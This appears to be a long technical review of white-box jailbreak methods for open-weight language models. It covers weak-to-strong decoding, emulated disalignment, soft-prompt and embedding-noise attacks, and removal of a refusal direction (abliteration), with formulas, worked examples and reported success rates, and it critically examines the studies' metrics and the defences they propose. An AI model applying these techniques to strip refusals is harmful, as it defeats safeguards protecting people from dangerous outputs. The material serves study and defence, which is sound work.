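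A higher strength also magnifies noise in the small models. For example, suppose a third token makes no sense in context. The large model gives it a probability of 0.0001, the small unsafe model 0.001 and the small safe model 0.000001. All three probabilities are very low, but the small unsafe model's is 1,000 times the small safe model's. The nonsense token ends up with 15% of the probability at strength 1 and 96% at strength 2.

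The small models influence the reply most near its start. Zhao and colleagues compared safe and unsafe Llama 2 models over 500 replies and found that the models' predictions became more alike as a harmful reply went on, as expected under the shallow-alignment account. The ratio then drifts towards 1, so the large model writes more of the text on its own. Zhao and colleagues describe the attack as an automated version of prefilling, in which the small models supply the opening.

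### How much the large model adds

Zhao and colleagues used small models of 7 billion parameters to attack each of five large models. The table gives results on AdvBench. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of a random 30% of the replies on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Large model | ASR, no attack | ASR, attacked | Harm score, small unsafe model alone | Harm score, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 1.3% | 99.4% | 3.47 | 3.84 |
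| Llama 2 70B | 0.2% | 99.2% | 3.47 | 4.07 |
| Vicuna 13B | 85.0% | 100.0% | not given | 4.23 |
| Baichuan2 13B | 67.7% | 99.2% | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| InternLM 20B | 92.1% | 100.0% | 3.87 | 4.54 |

The attack also had an ASR of 99% to 100% on MaliciousInstruct, a list of 100 requests. Against the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, its ASR on the same list was over 95%.

These ASRs count every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. That probably explains why the unattacked Llama 2 13B had an ASR of 38% on French requests, even though a separate scoring model rated its replies about as harmless as its English refusals. The phrase check may have missed refusals in French.

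The more serious problem is that the small unsafe models alone had ASRs of 96.5% to 99.6% on AdvBench. Anyone able to carry out this attack already has a model that will answer harmful requests, so the only reason to use the large one is to get better answers. Harm scores were 0.4 to 0.7 points higher with the large model, which suggests that it does improve the answers. Harm scores also distinguish this attack from cruder ones. Choosing the best of 20 temperature settings gave an ASR of 94.0% on Llama 2 13B, but a harm score of only 2.43.

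GPT-4's harm ratings mostly measure how fully a reply complies with the request, not whether its information is correct or hard to find. In the paper's example, a reply about tax fraud that scored 5 consists largely of general statements about false returns and penalties. Human raters agreed with the automatic judge about which of 100 attacks had succeeded, but their harm ratings correlated only moderately with GPT-4's (0.47).

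Zhao and colleagues also tried an ordinary base model as the unsafe helper, so the attacker doesn't have to fine-tune one. The ASR fell to 39.8% on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 35.7% on the largest. A base model differs from a chat model in much more than refusal, so the ratio may have undone other useful training.

### Cost and a partial defence

Each token needs a forward pass through all three models, although the paper advertises "just one forward pass". Two models with 7 billion parameters each add about 20% to the computation for a 70-billion-parameter target. A pair with 1.3 billion parameters each adds only 3.7% and still reached an ASR of 74.0%. The proportion added is higher for smaller targets, and the larger pair would more than double the computation for a 13-billion-parameter target. Writing the opening of the reply takes even less computation, because it needs no other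 model while the target runs.

As a defence, the researchers trained Llama 2 13B to give lower probability to 200 harmful answers. This barely affected its mathematics score, and it reduced the success rate of attacks that change the sampling settings by 20 to 40 percentage points. The success rate of the weak-to-strong attack fell by only 5 to 10 points, although the paper's introduction gives the reduction as 20%. Because that rate started near 100%, the defended model would still comply with most requests.

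### The same arithmetic for other purposes

*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) used two small models to make a large base model behave like a chat model without training it, before the method was used to attack refusals. It subtracted the logits of Llama 2's small base model from those of the small chat model and added the difference to the logits of the 70-billion-parameter base model. On ToxiGen, which tests whether a model continues hateful text, the share of toxic replies fell from 67.4% to zero, so the same arithmetic can add refusals as well as remove them.

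On average, this method closed 88% of the gap between the large base model and Meta's own chat version, but it was less effective for reasoning. On school mathematics problems, the base model scored 9.6%, the adjusted model 32.0% and the large chat model 51.8%, so the method closed only about half of the gap. The small chat model scored 23.0% by itself.

Liu and colleagues also point out that the terms can be regrouped. In the attack's notation at strength 1,

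$$z_L + (z_U - z_S) = z_U + (z_L - z_S).$$

The right-hand side starts with the small unsafe model's prediction and adds the difference between the large model's prediction and the small safe model's. If those two predictions are the same, they cancel, and the attacker gets the small unsafe model's answer. The large model therefore helps only where it has learned something that the small safe model hasn't.

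#### Reversing alignment without a trained helper

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Emulated Disalignment*, use just two models, a base model and its safety-trained version:

$$P(y_t) \propto \frac{P_{\text{base}}(y_t)^{1+\alpha}}{P_{\text{safe}}(y_t)^{\alpha}}.$$

They derive the formula above by treating safety training as training to maximise a reward. The trained model gives more probability than the base model to replies that earn a high reward, so the logarithm of $P_{\text{safe}}/P_{\text{base}}$ recovers the reward, up to a constant for each request. Training the base model to minimise that reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point, would give this formula for whole replies. Applying the formula one token at a time approximates the result without any training.

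With a hostile system prompt, the base models gave harmful replies to 15% to 27% of a mixture of harmful and harmless requests. Emulated disalignment raised this to 27% to 58%. In three of the four model families, the rate rose to about 1.7 times that of the base model, less than the doubling Zhou and colleagues report. As they increased the strength of the attack, the rate typically rose and then fell.

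They also argue that better safety training gives an attacker more to reverse. In a controlled experiment, safer models generally became more harmful under the attack, except for the most heavily trained ones, whose replies became too brief to be very harmful. The argument also depends on the attacker having a suitable base model, and a base model has no refusal training to defeat.

### Treating the models as forecasters

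Multiplying by a ratio is a plausible way to undo refusal training, but there could be better ones. In *Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration*, Lu, Guo and Kong (2026) look for them by treating each model as a forecaster of the token that would have come next before safety training. In this framing, the large model is capable but systematically biased, and the small models help correct its bias. They present this as a modelling choice, not a description of how alignment works.

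They make two assumptions. The small unsafe model must be calibrated, which means that when it gives a token a 30% chance, that token is the pre-alignment outcome 30% of the time. The small safe model must correctly predict the large model's average forecast, given what the small unsafe model says. If forecasts are scored by cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome, multiplying at strength 1 then gives the best guaranteed improvement:

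$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}(P_L) - \text{loss}(\tilde P)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_v P_U(v)\ln\frac{P_U(v)}{P_S(v)}\Big].$$

(The paper's main theorem prints the left side with the opposite sign, but its proof supports this version.) In the two-token example, the sum on the right is $0.8\ln 9$, or about 1.76. If the small models are only approximately right, the guarantee weakens as their errors grow. It also covers improvement only over the large aligned model, not over the small unsafe one, so it doesn't show that the attack is worthwhile for someone who already has the small unsafe model.

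A different way of scoring forecasts, by squared error, leads to addition: $P_L + P_U - P_S$, with a correction to keep the probabilities valid. Addition is less sensitive to noise but can react too weakly. Lu and colleagues therefore propose a hybrid. It multiplies the probabilities of tokens that the small unsafe model finds less likely than the small safe one does. It then divides the freed probability among the other tokens, according to how much more likely the small unsafe model finds them. Applied to the earlier example with a nonsense token, the rules give:

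| Rule | Refuse | Comply | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, strength 1 | 16% | 69% | 15% |
| Addition | 15% | 85% | 0.1% |
| Hybrid | 11% | 89% | 0.1% |

The hybrid differs most from multiplication when the large model is almost certain to refuse. If the large model gives compliance a probability of 0.01% and the small models are as before, multiplication raises that to 0.8%, while the hybrid raises it to 89%. Nearly all of the 89% comes from the small models, because the hybrid doesn't need the large model to assign compliance a substantial probability.

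#### Results on newer models

Lu and colleagues tested the rules on Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS-120B, using 200 requests from each of HarmBench and StrongREJECT. On Llama, the hybrid was competitive with the other rules. On GPT-OSS, it was the only one that worked well, and the ASR of every other method stayed below 30%. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the hybrid's stability, though its behaviour with a very confident target may also have helped.

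However, the hybrid's attack success rate on GPT-OSS only matched that of its small helper, a modified 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS that someone had already uploaded. As with Llama 2, the case for using the large model depends on the quality of its answers.

A separate experiment measures this more directly with mathematics questions, whose answers are either right or wrong. The large model was a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 that other researchers had trained to refuse mathematics questions. The ordinary 8-billion-parameter version was the unsafe helper, and a version with the same refusal training was the small safe model. The table gives the share of all questions each model answered correctly on MATH, a set of competition problems, with 300 questions per level.

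| Difficulty | Small helper alone | Large model before refusal training | Large model attacked with the hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 61% | 70% | 79% |
| Level 3 | 37% | 52% | 55% |
| Level 5 | 10% | 22% | 19% |

The attacked model did much better than its helper, so it must have been using the large model's ability. This is stronger evidence than the harm scores. On GSM8K, a set of easier problems, the gap was only three points, 88% against 85%.

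The attacked model unexpectedly beat the original at level 1. Lu and colleagues attribute apparent gains in accuracy to its skipping harder questions. But skipping questions can't raise the share of all questions answered correctly, so chance or a difference in test conditions must also have played a part. The small models also matched the target unusually well, since both sizes had learned to refuse in the same way. The researchers did not run a comparable test of ability on GPT-OSS, where the hybrid's advantage was greatest.

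### What the attacker needs

The calculation uses every model's score for every token, and hosted services usually don't provide all these scores. The models must also fit in memory together, but Lu and colleagues ran all their experiments on a server with a single graphics processor.

The models normally need the same vocabulary, because the program combines their scores token by token. If one model treats "unhappy" as a single token and another splits it into "un" and "happy", there is no matching score to add. Models from the same family usually share a vocabulary, and sometimes models from different families do too. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to combine models that don't. For each possible next byte, the small unit of data computers use to store text, the method adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that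 would continue the text with that byte. Every model then has scores for the same 256 options. This is slower than generating whole tokens, and the paper applies it to benign uses such as proxy-tuning, not to attacks on refusal. Still, a developer can't rely on an unusual vocabulary to prevent this kind of attack.

An attacker can download an unsafe small model if someone has already uploaded one, or fine-tune their own. If a developer releases only a single large model with no smaller relatives, it is harder to find a pair of small models whose differences match the target's refusal training.

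The large model must also be better at the subject than the small model guiding it, or the combination may do little better than the small model alone. Liu and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in programming to guide Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter base model. The combination solved 70.7% of problems on one programming test, compared with 68.9% for the small model alone, and 50.6% on another, compared with 53.6%. If a developer had removed a dangerous subject from the large model's training data, an attacker would likewise get little more on that subject than the small model could already provide.

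## Optimising the input vectors directly

A soft prompt attack changes a model's input vectors, whereas decoding attacks act on its output scores. The attacker uses a program to adjust the numbers in a few input vectors until the model is likely to begin its reply with a chosen opening, rather than searching for words that get past a refusal.

Researchers first used soft prompts for harmless purposes. In *Learning How to Ask*, Qin and Eisner (2021) trained them to make language models fill in facts, and found that tests with ordinary wording had underestimated how much factual knowledge the models contained. The attack uses much the same method to get answers that a model would otherwise refuse to give.

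### Why vectors are easier to search than words

For any input vector, a program can calculate a gradient, which measures how much the probability of the chosen opening would change if each number in the vector changed slightly. The gradient is of limited use to programs that search over text, because they can only swap one token for another, and the new token's vector may be too far away for the gradient to predict the effect. These programs therefore use the gradient to guess which swaps will help, then run the model to test them. This sometimes takes thousands of runs per request, as Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026) note in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*.

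With vectors, the program can simply follow the gradient. Let $x$ be the request, $s$ the soft prompt placed after it, and $\hat{y}$ the chosen opening, $k$ tokens long. The program tries to minimise

$$L(s) = -\sum_{t=1}^{k} \ln P_M(\hat{y}_t \mid x, s, \hat{y}_{<t}),$$

which is small when the opening is likely. The weights stay fixed, and each step changes only the soft prompt:

$$s \leftarrow s - \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_s L(s)\big).$$

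The sign function keeps only the direction in which each number should move, so every number goes up or down by the same small amount, $\alpha$. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) tried several update rules in *Soft Prompt Threats* and found this one the most stable.

As a toy example, take a soft prompt of two numbers, $s_1$ and $s_2$, both starting at zero. Suppose the log-odds of the model opening with "Sure" are $-5 + 3s_1 - 2s_2$, so the probability starts at 0.7%. With $\alpha = 0.1$, each step raises $s_1$ by 0.1 and lowers $s_2$ by 0.1, which adds 0.5 to the log-odds. The probability is 50% after ten steps and 99.3% after twenty. The soft prompt is then $(2, -2)$, which does not have to be the embedding of any token.

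Real models aren't linear like this, so the program has to recalculate the gradient at every step. But it can also adjust far more numbers. Twenty vectors of 4,000 numbers each contain 80,000 in total, and changes that would hardly matter individually can add up to a large effect.

An attacker can optimise a soft prompt for a single request or look for a universal one that works on many. For a universal soft prompt, the program minimises the average loss over $N$ requests, each with its own opening:

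$$\min_s \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_i(s).$$

If the optimised vectors also work on requests outside that set, the attacker only has to optimise them once. They are easy to share because twenty vectors of 4,000 numbers take up only about 160 kilobytes at 16 bits per number. However, they are made for one particular model.

### The 2024 results

Schwinn and colleagues tested their attack mainly on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral. They also attacked versions of Mistral and Llama 3 hardened with a method called circuit breaking, whose developers had reported success rates near zero for almost every attack they tried. With a separate soft prompt for each HarmBench request, the ASR was 100% on every model, hardened or not, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

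Attacks that search for text did less well overall. One of them also reached 100% on the ordinary models, but it needed a handwritten template for each model, and none existed for the hardened ones. Soft prompts took an average of 1.1 to 1.4 seconds to compute, while the text attacks took 213 to 2,216 seconds. The soft-prompt times are nearly the same for the hardened models, although the researchers allowed ten times as many steps there, so the reported times probably cover only the steps up to the first success.

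Two features of the test make the 100% success rate less impressive. First, Schwinn and colleagues checked the model's output at 20 points during the optimisation and counted a request as a success if any of the replies was harmful. In an earlier version of the paper, repeated checks raised the rate on Llama 2 from 68.5% to 100% on a different list of requests. Second, they generated each reply with the chosen opening already in place, so the test combined a soft prompt with a prefill. They included no baseline with the prefill alone, which can be a strong attack by itself. The results on the hardened models are the most informative, because other attacks had mostly failed on those models.

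Universal soft prompts did nearly as well. When optimised on half of the HarmBench requests and tested on the other half, they reached an ASR of 91.6% on Llama 2, 97.5% on the hardened Mistral and 96.3% on the hardened Llama 3.

#### Fluency

Schwinn and colleagues found that the attack lowered the perplexity of the replies on every model they compared, even though the optimised vectors match no real words. Lower perplexity means that a language model finds the text more predictable, which suggests the replies were not gibberish. The replies' toxicity scores rose significantly for Llama 2 and Mistral but not for Vicuna.

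Low perplexity doesn't prove that an answer is good, however, because endlessly repeated text is also very predictable. When the researchers started the optimisation from a repeated character, the hardened models often just repeated that character. The researchers avoided this by starting from an ordinary sentence. They did not check whether the harmful replies were correct.

#### Reading answers from the middle of the model

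The same study looked for answers that appear inside a model but not in its output. A model normally computes logits from the residual stream only after the last layer, but a program can also compute them after each earlier layer and find the token with the highest logit. In a model with 32 layers, this gives 32 top tokens at each position. The model adds only the last layer's token to the text and continues as usual.

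Schwinn and colleagues used this attack on a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. They asked it 55 questions about the books and counted an answer as correct if it contained the right keyword. The best soft prompts got correct answers to 25.5% of the questions from the last layer alone and 30.9% from all layers together. The last layer gave the most correct answers of any single layer, and the first 16 gave none.

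The difference between 25.5% and 30.9% is three questions. Each extra layer also gives another chance to match the keyword, so the difference is weak evidence that the middle layers contain answers the output lacks. Sampling 100 replies to each question without a soft prompt got about 28%, so much of the success may come from having many tries.

### Attacks from 2026

In 2024, Schwinn and colleagues placed new vectors after the request because they worried that altering the request's own vectors would degrade the replies. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) alters the request's own vectors and reports that most replies stay on topic. The changes are so small that every altered vector is still closest to its original token.

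In October 2026, Dubey and colleagues compared several attacks on six open-weight models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They also proposed a simpler attack that needs no gradients. It adds random noise to the request's vectors and retries with new noise until a harmful reply appears. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the replies, and the team read every one it marked as harmful. The table gives the share of 100 requests for which each method got at least one harmful reply in 20 tries.

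| Model | No attack | Soft prompt | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 58% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13% | 95% | 93% |
| Phi-4-mini | 16% | 75% | 100% |
| GLM-4 9B | 56% | 88% | 100% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 99% | 70% | 100% |

The paper reports a 100% success rate for random noise on all six models, but the last seven requests to Qwen2.5 took up to 160 tries. SmolLM3 and Mistral rarely refused even without an attack. The soft prompts lowered the success rate on Mistral, perhaps because they damaged some replies.

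The soft prompts did worse here than in the 2024 study, averaging 81%. A difference in how the two studies used their 20 tries may partly explain this. Dubey and colleagues sampled 20 replies, which were usually very similar for every attack except random noise, whereas the 2024 study tested soft prompts from 20 stages of the optimisation.

Random noise works surprisingly well, and the paper doesn't explain why. Noise may act like a higher temperature, making rare replies more common. With too little noise the model still refuses, and with too much it produces nonsense, so the researchers chose an amount for each model using a sample of harmful requests. Several of the requests that only random noise could get through are debatably harmful, since they ask for a treatment plan for a patient with AIDS or schizophrenia, or for a bot that recommends investments.

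None of the six is among the most capable open-weight models, so these results don't show how well such attacks work on the models that matter most for a release decision.

### A threat to released weights and a stress test

An attacker can't send a soft prompt to a hosted service, because the service accepts only text, and text produces only vectors that are in the model's embedding table. Replacing each optimised vector with the nearest token generally undoes the attack. With the 2026 method that alters the request's own vectors, this replacement restores the exact original request, which the model presumably still refuses.

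Nordby (2025) uses soft prompts to test models in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* and considers soft prompts resistant to misuse, because they are a realistic attack only when users have access to the model's parameters and input embeddings. Users of an open-weight model have this access, but they are limited by equipment and skill, since calculating gradients takes more memory than running the model. A prefill needs neither gradients nor programming, so a soft prompt is mainly attractive against a model that resists simpler attacks.

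Soft prompts can also be used indirectly, to generate text attacks. Schwinn and colleagues used a universal soft prompt to make Llama 2 write jailbreak prompts, which it otherwise declined to do. With 200 of these prompts for each new request, the attack success rate was 43.6%. They suggest that this use of soft prompts could help attackers against hosted models.

Developers can use soft prompts to look for the worst a model can do. If an attacker who can choose any input vectors fails, a text-only attacker should fail too. But *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that, without limits, embedding attacks "essentially always succeed against all methods" of defence. Unlimited attacks are therefore a poor way to compare defences.

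Successful attacks in that study hardly changed the vectors' length or direction, so limiting how far the vectors may move would have constrained the attacker little. The researchers instead let the attacker change only some of the numbers in each vector, for example 112 of the 3,584 in a Gemma 2 model. They could then rank defences by the share of numbers the attacker needed to change, though a real attacker can change all of them.

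### Does the soft prompt contain the answer?

If optimisation can make a model output almost anything, a harmful reply may not show that the model contained harmful knowledge. The optimiser could have encoded the answer in the soft prompt for the model to reproduce.

*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) found a single input vector that makes Llama 3.1 8B reproduce a text of up to 1,568 tokens, with its weights unchanged. The model's ability to predict ordinary text explains some of this, but one vector was also enough for nearly 800 random tokens. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers holds 65,536 bits, while 800 random choices from 100,000 tokens need only about 13,300.

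Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, showed that optimised soft prompts can mislead a test of whether a model has forgotten something. They asked questions about invented writers, whom an ordinary model can't know about, and optimised soft prompts for each question until the model gave the exact answer. Llama 2 needed an average of 3.07 vectors when it had never seen the material, 2.95 after training on it, and 3.06 to 3.40 after various attempts to make it forget. The number of vectors therefore did not indicate what the model knew. A single vector could also make a model produce 150 random characters, longer than any answer in the test.

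#### Where the information can come from

In that experiment, the researchers already had the answer and used it as the optimisation target. An attack on refusals normally targets only an opening that agrees to help. The gradient then depends on the request, the opening and the model's weights, so details in neither the request nor the opening have to come from the weights. Schwinn and colleagues also checked that the openings for their Harry Potter questions did not reveal the answers.

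Someone who knows the answer can also add information by choosing among many replies, but picking one of 20 adds at most $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3 bits. That is enough to identify the right answer to a multiple-choice question but too little to produce a page of instructions.

A second control is to test a soft prompt on requests it wasn't optimised on. The universal soft prompts that worked on the unseen half of HarmBench can't have contained a separate answer to each request. With a soft prompt optimised on a quarter of the Harry Potter questions, the model answered 28.6% of the rest correctly, close to the 30.9% without a split.

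New test cases are less conclusive when the targets contain real subject matter. Schwinn and colleagues optimised a soft prompt on 527 pairs of sentences from the first Harry Potter book to make Llama 3 8B continue the first sentence of each pair with the second. On 100 unseen pairs, word overlap with the true continuation rose from a score of 0.11 to 0.22. They interpret this as extracting training data. But the soft prompt could have picked up the book's style and characters' names from the 527 pairs, which would increase the overlap even if the model had not memorised the passages.

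The clearest way to separate these explanations is to repeat the attack on a similar model that never saw the material. If the attack works equally well there, the soft prompt is probably supplying the content. Chen, Xu and colleagues make this comparison, and it would also work for a model whose developer had filtered its training data.

A soft prompt can store a particular chess game, but Nordby's experiment suggests that it can't easily supply the general skill of playing new ones. He trained soft prompts for two very small models on one month of online games and tested them on the next month's. Performance kept improving up to hundreds of vectors, but even the better model struggled to produce legal moves. By contrast, 64 vectors undid much of a small model's chat training, closing about two-thirds of the gap between its predictions of ordinary text and those of its base version.

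Inspecting the soft prompt itself is less reliable. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) found that, for almost any chosen text, there is a soft prompt whose nearest words spell out that text but which performs a quite different task nearly as well as the best soft prompts. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, instead have the model describe a soft prompt in words while it runs. The descriptions are often accurate for ordinary tasks, so the method might reveal a hidden answer, but failing to find one wouldn't show that there is none.

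The objection is therefore weak for attacks on refusal, as long as the target is only the opening of the response. However, these controls can't show whether the model knows the rest of the answer or makes it up. A model pushed into agreeing may invent the rest, and a judge that scores text on how specific and convincing it is may count the invention as a success. Questions with known answers, such as the mathematics problems that Lu and colleagues used for their attack with small models, would be a better test.

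## Steering activations away from refusal

A soft prompt changes the vectors that enter a model. With activation steering, the attacker changes the residual stream between layers, so they don't have to search for an input that produces the internal state they want. They still need to know which direction to shift the activations in, and simple averaging of activations is often enough to find one.

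### Finding a refusal direction

The usual method comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran each model on a set $H$ of harmful requests and a set $B$ of harmless ones, and recorded the residual stream $h(x)$ at a particular layer and token position. The difference in means is

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x).$$

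Much of the variation between individual requests, such as in their length, roughly averages out, leaving whatever consistently distinguishes the harmful requests from the harmless ones. Dividing $r$ by its norm gives a unit vector, $\hat r$.

Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions, and that activations averaged $(3,4)$ on harmful requests and $(1,4)$ on harmless ones. The difference between these averages is $r = (2,0)$, which scaled to unit length is $\hat r = (1,0)$. An attacker can use this direction in two ways.

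The first method adds a multiple of the vector, $h' = h + \alpha r$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ moves the average harmless request to $(3,4)$, where the model would normally refuse, and setting $\alpha = -1$ moves the average harmful request to $(1,4)$, where it would normally help.

The other is to project the direction out:

$$h' = h - (\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r.$$

The dot product $\hat r \cdot h$ measures how far $h$ extends along the direction $\hat r$. If $\hat r = (1,0)$ and $h = (3,4)$, the dot product is 3, and subtracting $3\hat r$ from $h$ leaves $(0,4)$. The second number, which might represent the subject of the request, stays the same.

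Subtraction moves every vector by the same amount, so it moves the average harmless request from $(1,4)$ to $(-1,4)$, a region the model may never reach in normal use. Projection moves it only to $(0,4)$. Arditi and colleagues explain a difference they measured in Llama 3 8B this way. Both operations cut refusals to 1%, but subtraction raised the model's loss on its own ordinary replies from 0.195 to 0.441 (a higher loss means worse predictions), while projection raised it only to 0.213.

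### The 2024 experiments

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. For each model, they used 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests to calculate a candidate direction at every layer for each template token between the request and the reply. They chose the candidate whose removal best suppressed refusal on a separate set of requests. Adding it had to induce refusal, and removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless requests nearly unchanged. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where removing a direction might simply block the first word of a refusal.

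To test whether refusal depends on a particular direction in a model's activations, researchers removed that direction at every layer and token position and sent the model 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. The refusal score is the share of replies that contain a stock refusal phrase, and the safety score is the share that Llama Guard 2, a classifier, labels safe. In Llama 3 8B, removing the direction lowered the refusal score from 0.95 to 0.01 and the safety score from 0.97 to 0.15. At least 14% of the replies were therefore labeled safe even though they contained no stock refusal phrase. Removing the direction also reduced refusals and produced unsafe replies in the other models tested.

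One experiment tested whether adding the direction $r$ at a single layer is enough to cause refusal, using 100 harmless requests. The models began to refuse these as well. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying the information could be dangerous.

Removing the direction does more than block certain words. The altered Llama 3 8B still repeated a typical refusal sentence when the researchers asked it to, but it no longer refused the request that the sentence referred to.

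#### The system prompt still mattered

The team also tested six of the models on 159 HarmBench requests, with and without each model's default system prompt. The table gives attack success rates. The rates for the unaltered models are from runs with the system prompt.

| Model | Unaltered | Direction removed, with system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
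| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama 2's default system prompt tells the model to avoid harmful content, and the model still mostly followed that instruction without the refusal direction. The same prompt only reduced the attack success rate on Qwen 7B to 75.5%. Llama 2 can evidently refuse harmful requests without relying on this one direction, though a local attacker can bypass this by deleting the system prompt.

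#### Effect on general ability

Removing the direction lowered scores on general tests such as MMLU by less than 1% on average. The largest drop was in Qwen 7B's score on school mathematics problems, which fell from 48.1% to 41.8%.

TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, was an exception, with scores falling by 1.0 to 5.9 points in all 13 models. Arditi and colleagues note that its questions include conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to topics that models refuse to discuss. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama 3 8B corrected the premise, while the altered model suggested reasons for the secrecy.

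#### Where the direction comes from

The same direction distinguished harmful from harmless requests in the four base models that the researchers checked. Refusal training therefore seems to use a distinction the model learned in pretraining.

Some text attacks may suppress the same direction indirectly. In the smallest Qwen model, adding an optimised nonsense string to a harmful request made the activations along this direction resemble those for a harmless request. The components that contribute most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the string. This analysis covers only one string and one model.

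### Why removing the direction is equivalent to abliteration

The residual stream is the sum of a token's embedding and a vector $Wt$ from each component of the model, where $W$ is one of the component's weight matrices and $t$ is what the component has computed so far. Projecting out a direction is linear, so projecting it out of the sum has the same effect as projecting it out of each term.

Let $P = I - \hat r \hat r^{\top}$ be the matrix that projects out $\hat r$. If the stream $x$ no longer contains the direction, then $Px = x$, and removing the direction after the next component has added its vector gives

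$$P(x + Wt) = Px + PWt = x + W't, \qquad W' = PW.$$

The attacker can therefore replace $W$ with $W'$ once instead of intervening while the model runs. This method, called abliteration, requires the same edit to every matrix that writes to the residual stream, including the embedding table, and to any constant terms that the components add.

In the two-number example, suppose the embedding is $(1,1)$ and a layer adds $(2,3)$, for a total of $(3,4)$. Removing the component along $(1,0)$ from the total leaves $(0,4)$. Removing it from each part gives $(0,1) + (0,3)$, which is also $(0,4)$. A later layer may compute something different than it would in the unmodified model, but it receives the same input whichever way the component is removed.

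The two methods are equivalent only if the attacker removes the direction at every layer and position. If they remove it at just one layer, later layers can add it back. An attacker who subtracts a fixed vector at one layer can also make that change permanent by editing one constant term in the layer before.

Apart from rounding, any result for one method therefore holds for the other. For example, the HarmBench figures above come from models with edited weights, but they also apply to an attacker who removes the direction while the model runs. A defence against abliteration therefore has to withstand both attacks. Neither method needs examples of harmful answers, and Arditi and colleagues estimate that the computing costs less than $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model.

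### Is there only one refusal direction?

The 2024 tests show that changing one direction can control refusal, but not that it is the only such direction, since disabling any necessary part of a process stops it. Arditi and colleagues present their work as an existence proof and say that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) used optimisation to look for more directions and found several independent ones that can each mediate refusal. They describe these as forming "concept cones". A cone contains every vector of the form

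$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_k b_k, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

where $b_1$ to $b_k$ are its basic directions. On this account, the difference in means is just one of many vectors that would work. But Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, cite the same study as showing that a single direction captures much of refusal and that using more dimensions doesn't raise the attack success rate. The cones therefore matter more for understanding how a model refuses than for attacking it.

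#### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A difference in means can't separate recognising harm from deciding to refuse, because the harmful requests used to calculate it are also the ones the model refuses. Separating the two would take harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

Other researchers argue that harm and refusal have different directions. Zhao and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind the weak-to-strong attack, found harm-related directions at earlier layers and as early as the last token of the user's message. Zhang and Sun (2026) also distinguish a direction for detecting harm from one for refusing. If they are right, a model may still represent a request as harmful after an attacker has removed its tendency to refuse.

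The distinction could also explain why Arditi and colleagues found that a nonsense string suppressed the refusal direction, while Zou and colleagues (2023) found that such strings hardly changed a model's representation of harmfulness. Both findings could be right if the two groups measured different directions.

#### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to safety. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some refusals concerned hate speech or help with crimes, while others concerned requests that were incomplete, needed abilities the model lacks, or treated the model as a person.

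The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In Gemma 2 9B, typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, or angles of about 53 to 66 degrees, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. Directions for safety and content rules were more similar to one another than to those for incomplete or impossible requests.

However, adding any of the directions had much the same effect on refusal rates. The test used 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that each unsteered model refused half of each group. After steering along any of the 11 directions, Gemma refused at least 92% of both groups. The wording of its refusals varied with the direction. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person made it stress that it isn't human, while the one for incomplete requests made it express confusion.

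This similarity is partly a ceiling effect, since steering strong enough to make a model refuse nearly everything hides differences between directions. The direction for incomplete requests was an exception on two models, raising Llama 3 8B's refusals of harmful prompts only to 65% and leaving Qwen 7B's at 50%.

Removing the directions gave much less uniform results. The table gives the share of previously refused harmful requests that each model stopped refusing. The last column is for a direction that Joad and colleagues calculated from a mixture of all 11 kinds.

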